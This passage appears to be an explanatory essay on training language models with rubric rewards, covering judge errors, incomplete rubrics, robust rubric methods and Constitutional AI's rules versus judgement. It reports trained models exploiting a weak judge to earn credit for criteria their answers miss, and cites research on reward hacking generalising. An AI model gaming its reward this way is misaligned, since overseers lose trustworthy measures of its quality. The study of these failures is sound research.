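| Uses the patient's weight and his three blood readings | 3 | No | 0 |
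| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too quickly | −1 | Yes | 0 |

The weights add up to 23, ignoring the minus sign, so the reward is 13/23, or about 0.57. If the judge mistakenly overlooked the missing blood readings, it would award three more points and raise the reward to 0.70. If the model added an invented side effect to its answer, a judge that made no mistakes would still give it 0.57, because the rubric has no criterion that penalises invented side effects.

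RLVR is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has one criterion and a program can check it.

### The gains from rubric training

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Other language models wrote the rubrics, guided by a reference answer to each question, and GPT-4o-mini used them to judge the trained models' answers. In the baseline, GPT-4o-mini rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31 per cent higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for, and up to 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In that method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, which worked better than adding up points with fixed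 weights.

A smaller experiment helps to explain the gains. It used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
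| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Comparing each answer with a reference answer, without a rubric, raised the score by 7.8 percentage points. Using a rubric based on a reference answer added another 4.2 points. So a good deal of the benefit came from information about what a good answer contains, much as an answer key makes maths problems checkable. But a rubric written without a reference answer did as well as the reference alone.

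GPT-4o-mini also judged the finished models in the main comparison, so any consistent mistakes in its judgments could have raised the scores in both training and testing. The two scores based on arrests carry the same danger. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence in this respect, because a multiple-choice answer is right or wrong regardless of how the judge would rate its style.

### When the judge is wrong

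In their 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal, checked the judge. They trained models using the same rubrics, with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scoring the answers. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then applied the rubrics to the same answers. Since the answers and rubrics were identical, any difference in the scores came from the judges.

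At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, was the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
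| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the apparent progress was on criteria that the answers didn't meet. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the reward from the weak judge kept rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench gain lasted. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model.

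The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36.0 per cent of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, like the bicarbonate answer that gave the patient's weight but not his blood readings. In 34.6 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the other 29.4 per cent, the answer covered the right topic but didn't make the required point.

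A modest difference in accuracy can thus matter a lot once training begins. On 200 sets of answers marked by human experts, the weak judge's agreement with the experts was about 4 to 6 points lower than the strong judge's, on a 100-point scale that weights passes and failures equally. Someone choosing a judge from those figures alone might reasonably have picked the weak one because it was cheaper.

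Using a panel at every stage is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need one. The model writes some answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. As training makes the model more likely to meet the criteria unprompted, the two probabilities get closer. With the weak judge, they stopped converging around when the panel's scores peaked. This can help developers decide when to stop training, but it compares the model only with its own attempts to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

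### When the rubric is incomplete

To find omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent without it.

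The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The theorem on omitted features would predict this, and the rubrics' weighting suggests how it happened. About 90 per cent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent was on errors and other faults it should avoid. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is far easier than listing all the ways it might mislead. Even in HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics, 76 per cent of the weight was on things to include.

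A stronger judge can correct the first problem, where an answer gets credit for criteria it doesn't meet. It can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention, at least while it sticks to the rubric. But the stronger judge did help indirectly. In medicine, overall quality judged without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

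These results may overstate the harm. The "rubric-free" judges still had instructions to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one, so they were looking for the faults that the rubrics neglected. The study checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria against experts' marks, but not its preferences between whole answers. Each configuration was trained only once, and the rubrics' composition was only correlated with the decline.

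### Repairing the rubric

Adding criteria for faults may not help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed theirs, their model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that language models are poor at anticipating the mistakes that matter, which may take human experience.

A weighted sum also lets minor merits make up for a serious error. Suppose a second answer to the bicarbonate question recommends 300 mEq, twice the reference dose, but meets every other criterion in the rubric. It scores 18/23, or 0.78, and beats the short answer with the right dose. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this by giving no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion, so the overdose would score zero. Their method also separates the criteria that a program can check from those that need a judge. For example, a language model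 that hasn't seen the correct time might find the time stated in an answer, and a program then compares the two. On questions about images, the method raised the average across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with RLVR and reduced the number of bad answers that received credit. It still depends on somebody having listed the essential criteria.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) change the criteria during training. When they trained a model to write stories using only one criterion, such as a coherent plot, it kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the other half, which keeps the model from optimizing any one criterion for too long. The judge also compares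 answers with each other instead of scoring each one separately. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time, which is stronger evidence than another model's evaluation.

### Specific criteria and general ones

Designers also have to decide how specific the criteria should be. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked worse than criteria written for each question. Motwani and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On HealthBench, their method, which used the same 13 general criteria for every question, improved the original model's score by 14.6 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for rubrics written for each question. On the questions whose criteria several doctors had approved, the improvements were 25.4 per cent with the general criteria and 10.5 per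 cent with the question-specific rubrics.

Two details of Motwani and colleagues' experiment help reconcile the results. With a static rubric and no gradual introduction of criteria, the improvement on the full benchmark was only 8.3 per cent, so how the criteria entered training mattered a great deal. The researchers had also drawn their 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the criteria applied to medical conversations in general and closely suited the test.

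In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They write general principles for producing rubrics, and a judge model uses these to write new criteria for each pair of answers, based on how the answers differ. For example, if one answer is accurate but curt and the other is friendly but wrong, the criteria can address accuracy and tone, and the principles guide how much each should count. People can read and edit the principles without retraining the judge. The researchers refined the principles by testing how often the judge's verdicts matched human preferences on about 2,000 pairs of answers, so the principles could still leave out anything those people overlooked.

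### Rules or judgement

A developer can also train a model on the abstract goal itself. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, an AI model gives the training feedback, guided by a list of written principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether one general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, could replace a long list. The largest models they trained this way were harmless assistants that expressed no interest in gaining power, although the principle didn't mention power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

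That experiment is a useful starting point, but the models are old, and a model's statements about power are weak evidence of how it would act if it had an opportunity to gain some. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

Anthropic has since moved further towards general principles. Its earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between getting its model Claude to follow clear rules and cultivating judgement and values that Claude can apply in context. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* argues that a model needs to understand why its developers want certain behaviour to exercise good judgement in new situations. It accepts that specific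 rules and bright lines sometimes have advantages, including more predictable behaviour, and the constitution keeps some. Shany points out that the new constitution contains hard constraints and a ranking of priorities alongside its broad principles (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

Suppose a company's assistant has a rule never to reveal a customer's address. Customers know what to expect, and an auditor can search the logs for violations. A caller can't get an address by telling a moving story about a lost relative, because the rule allows no exceptions. If the assistant is instead told to respect customers' privacy, it must decide whether the story is a good enough reason to reveal the address, and a skilled liar may persuade it. But the rule's author may never have thought of a paramedic calling to find a customer who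 has collapsed, and an assistant with good judgement could handle that case better than the rule does.

Advocates of judgement also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. A model trained to add a warning to every medical answer might learn that warnings help patients, or it might learn to protect its developer from blame and then become evasive about other subjects. The training data would fit either lesson. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that narrow training can have wide effects when a model learns to hack rewards. But hacking a reward is very different from following a sensible rule, so their result shows only that a narrow rule could also affect behaviour elsewhere.

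The rubric experiments are also indirect evidence, because they measured the quality of stories and answers, not whether a model resists manipulation or behaves well when a mistake would be disastrous. They support the worry about narrow criteria by showing that a list of specific requirements can produce answers that are long and complete but less accurate. They also show that general criteria can work well when a developer introduces them carefully. A rule makes most sense where the forbidden act is easy to recognise and one wrong exception would do much more harm than many right ones would do good.

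### Checking a goal that is a principle

Training on a principle still requires a score. In Constitutional AI, a model has to judge which behaviour fits the principle, and like any evaluator it can judge only what it is shown. A principle of honesty may specify what to look for, but recognising an invented financial forecast also requires facts that the principle doesn't supply.

A person or model also has to interpret the principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on Kundu and colleagues to argue that a model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data. It may therefore favour the most common views in that data, in ways that are hard to notice before the model is in use. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an *essentially contested* construct, meaning that people hold conflicting ideas of what it is, and the good of humanity is surely another.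 Developers have to state which understanding of such a construct they intend before anyone can test whether a model has learned it.

Developers can adapt the tests of reliability and validity to the model's behaviour. Suppose they train a financial assistant to serve its users' long-term interests. To test reliability, they can present the same finances in different words, or add flattery, and see whether the advice changes. To test convergent validity, they can ask independent financial advisers who know the full facts to review a sample. If the advisers' approval depends mostly on how long or confident the answers are, the measure has poor discriminant validity. Checking users' debts and savings two years later would test whether highly rated advice predicts better finances.

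Developers can also use rubrics as tests that they keep out of training. A failed criterion can reveal a specific fault, such as ignoring a user's debts, although passing every criterion wouldn't prove that the advice was good. The tests become less useful if developers repeatedly choose whichever version of the model passes, because they are then selecting for the rubric. They can reduce this problem by writing new cases for each version and asking people outside the project to look for faults that no criterion mentions.

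Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its published constitution. They can check a hard constraint by looking for a single violation. To check a broad principle, they would need to agree on what the model should have done in each case, which is easiest when the model's reasons are available and somebody knows how its advice turned out.
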